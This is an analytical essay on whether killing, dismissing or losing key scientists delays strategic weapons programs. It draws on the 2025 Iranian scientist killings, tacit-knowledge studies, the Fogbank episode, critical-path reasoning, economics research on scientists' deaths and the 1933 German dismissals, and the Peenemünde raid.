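# Does Removing Key Scientists Delay Strategic Technology Programs?

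## How the loss of scientists could delay a program

States have tried to slow rivals' weapons programs by killing, arresting, expelling or hiring their scientists, or by persuading them to defect. In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, two political scientists report nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to deny an adversary weapons of mass destruction. By their count, at least four countries have done this, against nine national nuclear programs. The cases run from the race for German physicists at the end of the Second World War to June 2025, when Israel killed at least 14 Iranian nuclear scientists. A milder form of the problem now exists in artificial intelligence, where a few companies compete for a small pool of researchers. In each setting, the practical question is how long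 the loss delays the work.

Public debate over whether losing scientists delays a program tends to reduce to two slogans, that knowledge cannot be bombed and that know-how dies with the people who have it. Millennium Post's *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in attack on Iran's nuclear know-how* reported both positions. The British foreign secretary, David Lammy, told the House of Commons that "strikes cannot destroy the knowledge Iran has acquired over several decades." Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, said that losing "the whole group" had set the program back by "quite a number of years."

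Taken literally, the two men do not contradict each other. Lammy was talking about whether Iran could ever build a weapon, Zarka about when. Much of the wider dispute also mixes these two questions, and the remaining disagreement is over how many months or years a program is delayed. *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?* (Agahi, 2026) argues that killing experts does not eliminate expertise, but grants that it may slow technical work for a while. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* holds that the killings removed "needed expertise and hard-to-get management experience." It also quotes an Iranian official who said that hundreds of scientists could replace the dead, and the president of a university that had lost five, who conceded that filling the gap would take time. The Middle East Forum's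 *Is It True That Iran’s Nuclear Knowledge Can’t Be Bombed Away?*, an opinion article, makes the strongest claim, that such knowledge "can be reversed." It bases this on the killing of one chief scientist in 2020 and gives no figure for the delay.

### Removal and delay

A *removal* is any loss of a scientist from a program, including by death, dismissal, arrest, emigration, defection or hiring by a rival. The term deliberately covers events with different effects. A retired designer may still answer questions, a defector takes what he knows to the other side, and a murder frightens the victim's colleagues. But they all leave a gap in the staff, and the size of that gap can be compared across cases.

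*Program delay* is the extra time a program takes to reach a stated goal, compared with the time it would have taken without the removal. The same loss can delay one goal by years and another by very little. *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, separates the time Iran would need to rebuild its whole nuclear program from the time it would need to make one weapon. Iran could make the weapon years sooner, because it could use uranium that it had processed before the attacks.

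### Five ways a removal can act

The obvious effect is lost skill. If only one person knew how to perform a step, colleagues must learn it again, and how long that takes depends on what that person wrote down and taught to others.

The loss of management skill is less visible. A program leader knows which teams are stuck, which results to trust and how to get money and staff from the ministry. A successor may know the physics equally well but lack this knowledge and the leader's connections.

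Violent removals also frighten remaining staff and potential recruits. The CSIS analysts expect that some surviving Iranian experts will avoid working openly, and that Israel's evident penetration of the Iranian security services will make it harder to recruit for a secret program. Protective measures then slow everyone's work, including that of scientists no one has threatened. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*, a magazine essay, reports that Iran relocated surviving scientists with their families and replaced those who taught at universities. Taking experts out of the classroom may protect them, but it also stops them from training successors.

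The remaining effect could speed a program up. An attack can strengthen a government's resolve to build the weapon and lead it to increase the budget. Agahi's example is the law that Iran's parliament passed after the 2020 killing, which required the government to raise enrichment to 20 percent and install more advanced centrifuges. (*Enrichment* means raising the share of uranium-235 in uranium, the slow industrial step on one route to a bomb.) The law is weak evidence that the killing caused this expansion, because its demands were tied to relief from sanctions, a dispute that the killing did not start. The Georgia Tech paper describes a more general mechanism in which the public comes to see the dead as martyrs, and the government gains support and may redouble its effort.

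These effects last for different lengths of time. Losses of skill and management shrink as replacements learn, while fear and heavy security last as long as the threat does. Extra money helps most with tasks such as building more centrifuges, and least with tasks that depend on experience.

### Knowledge that documents do not hold

How long relearning takes depends on the kind of knowledge lost. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, examined this for nuclear weapons in a 1995 study that MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy, from *tacit knowledge*, the skill and judgment that people learn by doing and that documents do not fully convey. Their example in a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*,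 is riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few could explain.

Nuclear weapons design depends on judgment as well as equations and computers, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, who interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories on unclassified matters only. The designers' computer programs ran to as many as a million lines, yet the designers said that the programs left out major pieces of the physics. They regarded a prediction as "pretty good" if the measured explosive yield came within 25 percent of it. Designers used judgment to make up for these limits, and newcomers acquired it by working beside older designers. Someone with the right background in physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to set everything down in a classified textbook and could not.

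Few people had this judgment. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, while another put the late-1980s figure nearer seventy. Some of them had more experience than others. *Los Alamos Lab Tries to Stem the Decline of Bomb Know-How*, a *Wall Street Journal* report by Fialka, describes a designer who retired from Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, credited with 42 warheads, compared with the 45 that China had built and tested by then.

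Past attempts to copy nuclear weapons support the interviews. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists, with Stalin's full backing, took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Britain had more to start with, since over twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and some of them wrote a working manual from memory. Their copy still took five years and differed from the original. Planners in 1944 had expected a postwar atomic research establishment to have fewer than 400 people, but by the start of 1952 the British program employed over 5,000, not counting industrial workers. According to American officials, Pakistan later received a complete and tested Chinese design and still needed several years to master one of its main systems.

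If documents were enough, those copies should have been quick. But MacKenzie and Spinardi do not estimate how many months it takes to design a weapon. All these countries had to produce their own plutonium or enriched uranium while they worked on the bomb, so nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. They caution that their interviewees had a motive to stress judgment, since a ban on nuclear testing threatened their work, although laboratory staff who favored a ban did not deny that judgment mattered. Most interviewees had also worked on compact, sophisticated warheads with thin margins, and a crude bomb may need less experience. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb made the move faster than the Americans had, so not every step was hard to copy.

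MacKenzie and Spinardi's study offers support to both sides of the argument about killing scientists. Skill that exists only in people is lost when they die, which supports Zarka's side. But MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing about disarmament, and they had in mind a complete halt lasting perhaps two generations, long enough for the last practitioners to die without pupils. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of dismantling a whole weapons complex, along with its materials and institutions. When only some members of a working group are removed, the others can still teach. The Al Majalla essay places the Iranian losses in this category, as a setback of years that fell well short of ending the transfer of knowledge between generations. If the five-to-ten-year apprenticeship is any guide, losing a specialty would cause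 a delay of roughly that length in the worst case, in which no trained deputy survives and no foreign expert steps in.

### Fogbank

The United States accidentally created something close to this worst case for itself with Fogbank, the code name of a classified material in some of its warheads, including the W76, which submarines carry. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s, stopped in the 1990s and then tore down the production plant, keeping only a small pilot facility. In 2000 it began a program to refurbish the W76 and needed Fogbank again. By then, almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left, and few records of the process existed, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress.

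The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge, anticipated the danger. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005 and allow two years for relearning the process, with the first refurbished warhead due in September 2007. The plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches, and an urgent effort to fix them failed. The first warhead was delayed to September 2008. These problems cost $69 million: $22 million to sort out production, $23 million to develop a substitute material and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby.

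GAO blamed the delay on management. NNSA had let work at the pilot plant lapse when other programs needed the money, had shelved the idea of a substitute until 2007, and had given the warhead's program manager no authority over construction of the new plant. The auditors noted that the plant's start was late by almost exactly as long as the warhead was delayed. A commentator at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, read the audit as evidence of mismanagement, not of a shortage of expertise. In a reply reproduced in the center's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had ever lost the recipe but admitted that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the job. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, however, cites an article in the Los Alamos weapons laboratory's own journal titled "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained."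 The same group notes that people had used the story of lost knowledge to argue for designing new warheads.

The dates allow a reading that fits both accounts. NNSA was making usable Fogbank by the spring of 2008, about two years after the plant opened, and the planners had allowed two years for relearning. So the loss of nearly everyone who knew the process delayed work on one material by at most about two years, and any new plant would have needed part of that time anyway. The planners had started early enough to absorb this delay, but the plant opened late, which used up the margin, and the warhead slipped by a year. Whether that year counts as a delay depends on the goal, because NNSA raised its planned yearly output in order to finish the *last* warhead on the original date, although its own production officials doubted that they could keep up the pace without more resources.

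### The critical path

Fogbank shows how much a delay to a task can differ from a delay to a program. Project planners work out the difference using the *critical path*, which is the chain of tasks that sets a program's finishing date, and *slack*, which is the time a task can slip without moving that date.

In a hypothetical program, two tasks run side by side. Enrichment takes 24 months. *Weaponization*, the design, testing and assembly work that turns nuclear material into a working weapon, takes 12. The program finishes in month 24, so weaponization has 12 months of slack. If the head of weaponization dies or defects and the task takes 9 months longer, it ends in month 21. The program still finishes in month 24, when enrichment ends.

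Suppose instead that the country already has its enriched uranium. Weaponization is then the whole job. The program would have finished in month 12 and now finishes in month 21, so the same loss costs the full 9 months. Intermediate cases fall in between:

| Enrichment still to do | Finish without the loss | Finish with the loss | Program delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | month 24 | month 24 | none |
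| 18 months | month 18 | month 21 | 3 months |
| 12 months | month 12 | month 21 | 9 months |
| none | month 12 | month 21 | 9 months |

The program's delay equals the task's delay minus the slack, or zero if the slack is larger. An estimate of how badly a removal hurt one team is therefore of little use unless we also know what the rest of the program was waiting for.

Slack also changes with management and with earlier losses. A government that wants to save money may start weaponization only in month 12, so that both tasks end together. The program then has no slack, and a 9-month setback delays it by 9 months. In the 24-month case, the first loss caused no delay because it used up only 9 of the 12 months of slack. A second loss of the same size would push the end of weaponization to month 30 and delay the program by 6 months. Both losses would have caused that delay, but someone who looked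 only at the first would conclude that removals have no effect, and someone who looked only at the second would attribute the whole delay to it.

### How many people hold each skill

The 9-month delay in that example was an assumption. Whether losing a person delays a task by 9 months or 9 days depends largely on whether somebody else can do the work.

Suppose a program has 20 specialists and loses 5 of them at random. A skill that only one person has is lost with probability 5/20, or 25%. If two people have it, both must be among the five, and the probability is 5/20 × 4/19, or about 5%. With three people, it is 5/20 × 4/19 × 3/18, or about 0.9%. Each additional trained person cuts the risk by a factor of about five or more.

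A program needs many skills at once, so it can be likely to lose at least one even when each is unlikely to be lost. Suppose a program loses five of its 20 specialists at random. Six skills are essential, and no specialist holds more than one of them. The chance of losing at least one skill is 87% if one person holds each skill, 30% if two do, and 5% if three do. These figures count only skills that are lost entirely. They leave out the extra workload for the remaining 15 specialists, who have to do the work of 20.

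Real losses are not random, which mostly makes them more damaging. People trying to hurt a program target those they believe are important, who are more likely than average to be the only ones with a particular kind of judgment or authority. Reputation is a poor guide to this, since a scientist known abroad may have been an administrator for years while an obscure engineer keeps a process running. Colleagues who share a skill also tend to share a department, a building and a boss, so a purge, an air strike or a job offer to a whole team can remove all of them together. If two holders of a skill always leave or stay as a pair, the second adds no protection, and the risk is back near 25%. Retirement can also remove a whole group. The Fogbank workers had learned their trade in the same years at the same plant, and when the plant closed there was no younger group to teach. Emigrants and defectors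 choose to leave, and those with the best prospects elsewhere find it easiest to go.

Governments that expect to lose scientists can spread knowledge among more people. Al Majalla quotes a former head of Iran's atomic agency as saying in April 2025 that the country's nuclear knowledge was spread across teaching and research nationwide rather than held in any one organization, though he had an obvious reason to say so. General nuclear science is also easier to spread than a weapons designer's judgment, and a program's exposure depends on how many people have the scarcest skill it needs.

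### Why the delay is hard to measure

Measuring a delay requires estimating when the program would have finished if its scientists had not been killed, which no one can observe. A program that lost a scientist and took ten years might have been delayed by two years or not at all. Comparing it with programs that nobody attacked does not solve this problem, because attackers do not choose targets at random. Tobey (2012), in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets*, argues that states attempt such killings out of desperation, when they see no military or diplomatic answer to a threat to their existence. If so, the attacked programs may be closer to success than others, or harder to stop by other means. They might then finish sooner than other programs even if the killings had delayed them considerably.

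The loss of scientists also tends to coincide with other setbacks. In June 2025 Israel killed scientists and bombed nuclear facilities in the same campaign. The Georgia Tech paper calls this combination atypical but adds that states have long used several tools against one program over time. The critical path makes the effects hard to separate. In the earlier example, enrichment takes 24 months and weaponization takes 12. If bombing adds 12 months to enrichment and killings add 9 to weaponization, the program finishes in month 36 instead of month 24. Many observers will attribute part of that delay to the killings, although the bombing alone accounts for all of it. The effects are also hard to separate in the smaller case of Fogbank, where the missing staff and the late plant both affected the same twelve months.

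Secrecy hides most of the evidence needed to separate the causes of a delay. Weapons programs conceal their schedules, their staff lists and the names of deputies who have taken over. The attacker has reason to exaggerate the damage and the victim to play it down, and neither will publish the evidence. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that every nuclear weapons program after China's had been covert, so very little about them was reliably known. Even the public report on Fogbank by Congress's auditors summarizes a longer, classified one, and NNSA will not say what the material is or what it does. Civilian science is easier to study because researchers publish under their own names, and a team that loses a member to sudden death can be compared with a similar team that did not.

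## What deaths and dismissals did to civilian science

Most of what economists know about the effects of losing scientists comes from the sudden deaths of mid-career researchers and the Nazi government's dismissal of German professors after 1933. Economists treat both as *natural experiments*, events outside researchers' control that remove some people and not others, which lets them compare the two groups. A fatal heart attack is unrelated to whether the victim's colleagues were about to succeed, whereas attackers choose their targets.

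Ganguli and Waldinger report in *War and Science in Ukraine* that Ukrainian scientists published about 10 percent fewer papers after the Russian invasion. But about 5 percent of the most prolific scientists were by then publishing with a foreign affiliation, 22 percent of the top universities had suffered physical destruction, and collaborations with Russian scientists had dropped by more than 40 percent. These figures don't show how much of the decline in papers came from losing people.

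Even when a death is sudden, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. Comparing scientists' output before and after the death is misleading, because output rises and falls with age and journals publish more papers every year. Researchers usually use *difference in differences*, which pairs each scientist who lost a colleague with a similar one who did not, and compares the changes in their output. For example, if scientists who lost a colleague go from 10 papers to 11 while their matched counterparts go from 10 to 12, the death led to one paper fewer than the expected 12, a loss of about 8 percent, even though output rose.

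### When a star scientist dies

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, applied this method to American medical research. They began with 10,349 *star scientists*, elite researchers who made up about 5 percent of the field, identified by measures such as citations, grants, patents and prizes. They found the stars who had died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still doing research, and excluded 136 whose colleagues could have expected the death. On average, the remaining 112 died at 57 and had about 140 papers and 47 coauthors.

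After the star's death, the coauthors' output fell by 8.2 percent relative to the matched group, with each paper weighted by how often researchers cite its journal. Part of this decline was the loss of joint papers with the star. Counting only papers written without the star, output fell by about 5 percent.

The decline grew from year to year and became statistically distinguishable from zero only three or four years after the death, and the coauthors never recovered. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that the effect was delayed because it takes time to use up a star's last ideas, and because American medical grants run for three to five years, so a coauthor may not feel the loss until the next application. The lack of recovery makes grief an unlikely explanation. When the researchers reran the analysis with invented death dates for the comparison group, the effect was zero.

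Interrupted joint work probably does not explain most of the coauthors' losses, because most of them were not working with the star at the time. An average of nine years had passed since their last joint paper. Recent and frequent coauthors lost slightly more than the others, but the difference could be chance. The star's influence over funding does not explain the losses either, because coauthors of stars who had sat on grant panels did no worse than the rest. Working at the same institution as the star also made no difference.

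Azoulay and colleagues estimate that output fell by a further 12.2 percent among the quarter of coauthors whose topics were closest to the star's, judging by the keywords on their separate papers, on top of the fall of about 6.5 percent among the other coauthors. They conclude that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas, but they call the evidence circumstantial and could not rule out that some stars had helped their coauthors in unmeasured ways, such as by speaking to journal editors on their behalf.

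Si and Wang (2026) examined intellectual overlap more closely in *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity*, using the unexpected deaths of 63 eminent life scientists between 1995 and 2008. For each of 9,263 pairs of scientist and coauthor, they measured the intellectual distance between the two, based on which journals each published in and how much those journals drew on the same literature. They compared the closest 40 percent and the most distant 15 percent with the pairs in between.

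Close coauthors produced less high-quality work. Their output weighted by journal fell 18.3 percent relative to the middle group, and they wrote 10.6 percent fewer papers among the most cited 15 percent. Distant coauthors showed no significant loss on either measure. But the total number of papers fell 11.1 percent for close coauthors and 13.5 percent for distant ones, while the middle group held steady.

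Si and Wang propose that close partners lose ideas, while distant partners lose a skill they do not have themselves. A biologist who has always relied on one statistician can still think of experiments after the statistician dies, but will finish fewer of them. The evidence is weaker for the loss among distant partners. Si and Wang drew the boundaries between their groups after looking at the data, and a formal test of whether losses are larger at both extremes was inconclusive, although other boundaries and measures of distance gave similar results.

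### Whether someone else does the work

These studies follow individuals, but a field can keep progressing when individuals slow down. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) measured activity in whole subfields after the deaths of 452 star scientists. They used a text-matching algorithm to find all articles, by any author, on topics similar to those of each star's papers from the previous five years. They did the same for comparable stars who had not died.

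After star scientists died, publications by their former collaborators in the stars' subfields fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison subfields. Publications by everyone else in those subfields rose by 8.6 percent. Because the collaborators were far outnumbered, this increase fully offset the decline within five years. The 20.7 percent decline is much larger than the 5 to 8 percent in *Superstar Extinction*, but it counts only articles within a narrow subfield, and some collaborators may have switched to publishing on other topics.

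After a star died, most of the scientists who entered the subfield were outsiders rather than the star's established rivals. They worked on the subfield's mainstream problems but drew on other literature and seldom built on the star's own papers, and their articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the star. Fewer entered subfields where the star's surviving collaborators were a tight group or held positions that let them control funding and publication.

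Only 185 of the 452 stars died suddenly, and 229 died after a long illness, which would have given some of them time to prepare a succession. The results hold for each group separately. The life sciences setting is a greater limitation. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organized differently, particularly "big science," in which expensive equipment concentrates the work in one or a few large teams. Weapons programs resemble big science more than a medical subfield of small independent laboratories.

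Studies of inventors are closer to the conditions of a strategic program, because most inventors work for an employer who wants a result. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2015) used American patent and tax records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. The inventors who died were ordinary ones, not stars. Eight years after a death, the inventor's former co-inventors were producing 15 percent fewer citation-weighted patents than they would have otherwise and earning 4 percent less. Most of the loss came from inventions that the pair would have made together, and it was larger in close-knit teams. The researchers attribute it to *team-specific capital*, the experience that makes two people productive with each other and that neither can take to a new partner.

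Jaravel and colleagues found no significant negative effect on inventors who worked for the same employer but had never patented with the inventor who died. Those coworkers produced slightly more patents afterward, perhaps because the death opened up promotions and resources.

Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (*Filling the Gap*, 2026) found an even smaller effect inside companies. They studied the unexpected deaths of 845 inventors in Germany and about 3,500 surviving co-inventors. Survivors' patents fell by 8 percent, or 14 percent after adjusting for quality, when the co-inventor who died had worked for a different organization. The effect was close to zero when both had worked for the same one.

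The difference seems to depend on how well employers manage knowledge and hire. In organizations that did both poorly, losing a colleague caused a sizable decline in the survivor's output. In organizations that did both well, the survivor's output rose, with more patents that drew on the company's internal knowledge or involved new colleagues. Even so, losing a high performer significantly reduced the survivors' output, while losing a low performer could raise it.

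The death of a worker can also affect which products a company makes, as well as patenting by surviving co-inventors. In *Lost Knowledge and New Products*, Akerman and Holzheu (2026) found that Swedish firms were less likely to start making a product after the death of a worker who knew it from an earlier job. For a worker with average experience, the chance of entering that product line fell by about 0.7 percentage points, or 27 percent of the usual rate. A firm that cannot yet make a product has no other employees who know how, and it may have been counting on that worker to teach them.

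### The dismissals of 1933

Unlike individual deaths, the Nazi dismissals can show what happens when a program loses a large part of its staff at once. A law of April 1933 removed Jewish and politically unwelcome people from the German civil service, which included university professors. Within two years, between 13 and 18 percent of the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities had lost their posts, leaving Germany fewer scientists to recruit for its wartime uranium project. Many departments lost nobody, but the mathematics department at Göttingen, then one of the world's leading centers, lost more than half its staff.

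Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the effect of these dismissals with that of the Allied bombing that later destroyed many university buildings. He assembled data on the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German and Austrian universities at seven dates from 1926 to 1980, together with their publications and citations. For each department, he also worked out the share of scientists dismissed and the share of buildings destroyed. In simplified form, his regression is:

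output of a department in a given year = the department's usual level + the general level for that year + *a* × share of staff dismissed + *b* × share of buildings destroyed

The usual level accounts for some departments having always been stronger, which is essential because the Nazis dismissed many scientists from the best ones. The general level accounts for whatever affected all German science in a given year, such as the disruption of the war. The estimates then show whether departments that lost more people, or more buildings, fell further behind their own earlier standing than departments that lost less. Estimating *a* and *b* separately for each later date shows how long the damage lasted.

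Losing 10 percent of its staff reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 percent of its buildings reduced it by 0.05. (A standard deviation measures how widely departments differ. If their output followed a bell curve, the staff loss would take an average department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and the building loss would take it to about the 48th.) The damage from bombing did not last, but the damage from the dismissals was still there in 1980, almost half a century later, when nearly everyone who had worked beside the dismissed scientists would have retired.

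Waldinger traces this persistence to hiring. Departments that had lost good scientists then hired weaker ones, who in turn attracted other weaker scientists. Losing stars did much more damage than losing other staff, because stars attract other successful scientists.

Waldinger's earlier study of the same dismissals, *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), seems at first to contradict this. He found that scientists who kept their posts were no less productive after their colleagues were dismissed, even when those colleagues were of very high quality. The study covers physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938.

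One finding concerns individual productivity and the other concerns a department's total output. Suppose a department has ten people, of whom two stars write six papers a year each and the other eight write two each, for a total of 28. If the government dismisses the stars, the other eight still write two papers each, but the department's output falls to 16. Replacing the stars with people who write two papers a year raises output only to 20, where it stays until the department can attract someone as productive as those it lost.

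In an earlier version of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger reported that the quality of professors' coauthors strongly affected their productivity, while the quality of their local department did not. This agrees with the American evidence, in which a star's death hurt coauthors at other universities as much as those at the star's own. In the same version, he found that PhD students, unlike professors, did much better in departments with good professors, presumably because the students did not yet know anyone elsewhere.

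The regression behind the comparison between people and buildings measures how departments fared relative to one another, so it could overstate or understate Germany's total loss. If a talented young physicist who would have gone to Göttingen went to Munich instead, Munich gained from the move, and Germany lost less than Göttingen did. The regression also adjusts for the general level of each year, which would hide any harm that the dismissals did to every department equally.

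The other caution is that buildings are usually the easiest part of a laboratory to replace. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021), from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, describes a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialized equipment had a substantial and lasting fall in output. Waldinger's result therefore does not mean that bombing a plant full of custom-built machinery would do less harm than dismissing its staff.

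### What the receiving countries gained

A dismissed scientist, unlike one who has died, can go to work for another country, and many of the dismissed Germans went to the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) compared patenting by American inventors in the fields of émigré chemists with patenting in the fields of other German chemists who did not move to the United States. They estimated that after 1933, patenting rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields relative to the others.

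Émigrés might have gone into fields that were about to grow in America anyway. To address this, the researchers also used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when none of them could have chosen a topic with an American career in mind. They still found a substantial increase. The growth came mainly from people new to these fields, and established American inventors did not become more productive.

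The result was quite different when many Soviet mathematicians moved to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with Soviet specialties became less productive. They were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write an outstanding paper. The newcomers' own work made up for the loss, but Borjas and Doran found no sign that the total output of American mathematics grew much more than it otherwise would have.

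The number of places available probably explains much of the difference. American universities created few new posts for mathematicians in the 1990s, and journals added few pages, so the newcomers and the Americans competed for the same ones. In chemistry, the émigrés' ideas reached inventors throughout a growing industry.

Competition also affects the country that loses scientists. Borjas and Doran (2015), in *Which Peers Matter?*, followed the Soviet mathematicians who did not emigrate. They found strong competitive effects among people working on the same topics, so those who stayed benefited when their competitors left. But those who lost a high-quality coauthor suffered, as in the American studies of deaths. When scientists move to a rival country, that country therefore does not gain exactly what the other loses.

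### From papers to weapons programs

These percentages can be converted into delays only by assuming that work toward a goal slows in proportion to the number of papers published, which may not be true. On that assumption, an 8.2 percent drop in the remaining staff's output would stretch a 24-month task to just over 26 months. For the colleagues closest to the star in subject, whose output fell by roughly 17 percent in all, the task would take nearly 29 months. These estimates make a delay of many years look unlikely when most of a team survives.

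A small drop in average output can conceal the complete loss of one person's work. Suppose a scientist dies and 49 of 50 colleagues carry on as before, but one cannot continue at all. Average output falls by 2 percent, which an economist would struggle to detect. The loss would hardly matter in a university, but if that colleague's task is on the critical path of a weapons program, the whole program waits until someone else can do it.

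Coauthors in the American study took three or four years to show a measurable decline, partly because of grant cycles that a weapons program does not have. A program a year from finishing would be done before such a decline appeared. The harm would come from immediately losing whatever work the scientist was doing at the time of death. The academic studies measure this poorly, since most of the coauthors had no current project with the star.

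Replacement also works differently in a weapons program. A government can assign staff, raise salaries and call on other ministries, whereas a university cannot order a physicist to move to its laboratory. In this respect a weapons program resembles the German companies that filled vacancies so well that the survivors' output did not suffer. But those companies could advertise, while a secret program can recruit only people its security service trusts, usually its own citizens and sometimes only a small number of them. A classified laboratory also has no equivalent of the outsiders who moved into the subfields of star scientists who had died, since those outsiders had a published literature to read and needed nobody's permission to start.

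Weapons programs also need to reproduce a known result, while universities are supposed to produce new ones. Much of what a star scientist gives coauthors is a sense of which problems are worth working on. A country building its first bomb needs this much less, because other countries have already shown that a bomb can be built. It also would not benefit from an outsider with a fresh approach, who may be very good for science but could set back a team with an approved design to finish. But reproducing a known result still takes tacit knowledge, so the loss of hands-on skill may matter more in such a program than it does in the publication data. The Swedish study of new products is probably a better guide to a first weapon program than the studies of eminent professors, since it concerns organizations trying to do something that others can already do.

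The deaths in civilian science happened one at a time, from natural causes or accidents, so they gave colleagues no reason to fear for their own lives. The 1933 dismissals are closer to an attack on a program because they removed many people at once and threatened others. They also did the longest-lasting damage, but it built up over decades through weaker recruitment and, very likely, poorer training of students. A government that wants to maintain and improve an arsenal for fifty years has reason to worry about such damage, but one that needs a single working device within two or three years would be little affected unless the dismissals had also removed the only people who knew how to do a necessary step.

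## Case histories of killings and threats in Germany, Egypt and Iraq

Outsiders rarely learn at the time whether a weapons program has lost the only people who knew how to do a necessary step. Memoirs, captured papers and inspectors' reports sometimes reveal this decades later, so older cases are the most useful.

### What a count of cases can show

Political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark counted nearly 100 cases of targeting since 1944. *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* defines targeting by the attacker's purpose, and the definition covers losses as different as a physicist who goes to work for his captors, an engineer who goes home after a threat and a murdered designer.

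Killings probably make up about two thirds of the cases. In a talk listed in the Notre Dame International Security Center's *Targeting the Talent* (2022), Whitlark identified 48 killings. The 14 or more Iranian scientists who died in June 2025 would bring the total to at least 62, if both counts use the same criteria.

Jordan and Whitlark say the United States and Israel have allegedly carried out the most attacks, and that Britain and the Soviet Union were behind others. Since 1950, the most frequent targets have been scientists working for Egypt, Iraq and Iran. Jordan and Whitlark conclude that removing experts may delay a program but is unlikely to destroy it, and may increase a government's desire for the bomb.

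The count of 48 killings is better evidence of how often states use this tactic than of whether it works. Whitlark made this point in the 2022 talk, remarking that 48 is a small number if the strategy works and a large one if it does not. A state may repeat a tactic because it succeeded last time or because it has no better option.

The sample for judging effects is also much smaller than 100, because the data cover only nine programs. Ten deaths in one program count as ten cases but share one outcome, which is when, if ever, the country gets a weapon.

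Attackers also choose their targets selectively. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009) examined every instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Attacks were more likely when leaders believed that the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The study covered facilities, but the same fear probably guides attacks on people. If the most feared programs are also the ones that states are most determined to complete, killings would look less effective than they are.

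The bias could also run the other way, making attacks look more effective than they were. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a scholar of Iraq's nuclear program, writes in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that states have usually attacked enemies they suspected of starting work on a weapon, not those close to having one. Young programs often fail without being attacked. If half of them would have failed anyway, four or five of nine attacked programs would stop even if the attacks had no effect. Judging an attack therefore requires knowing how the program was doing beforehand and what else went wrong at the time.

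### Peenemünde, 1943

In the summer of 1943, the German army was developing the long-range rocket later known as the V-2 at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. The rocket had first flown successfully in October 1942, so its engine already worked. The British intelligence report *Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets* (1943; German History in Documents and Images) identified controlling the rocket in flight as the main difficulty and judged that production was probably still small. It suggested that Hitler wanted to use the rocket within months, while the engineers would rather wait until at least 1944. Bombing Peenemünde was the only immediate countermeasure it identified.

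The Royal Air Force bombed the German rocket center at Peenemünde on the night of August 17, 1943, and one of its main aims was to kill or disable the technical staff. The Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *The Bombing of Peenemünde* reproduces aerial photographs of the staff's housing estate from before and after the raid. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, the bombs destroyed at least three quarters of the estate's houses and apartment buildings, but most of the leading staff reached shelters and trenches. The first bombs fell on a camp for foreign laborers, killing hundreds of people who had no influence over the program.

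The raid killed two members of the rocket team, Walter Thiel, who ran engine development, and a chief engineer named Walther. Group Captain John Searby, who directed the bombers over the target, put the dead at 250 "scientific workers of varying degrees of importance" in an account published by The National Archives. The University of Florida's *Operation Hydra* estimates the total German death toll at about 180, from a count of memorial plaques in the local cemetery. Both figures can be right only if the plaques leave out many of the dead. Searby may have counted every kind of employee as a scientific worker.

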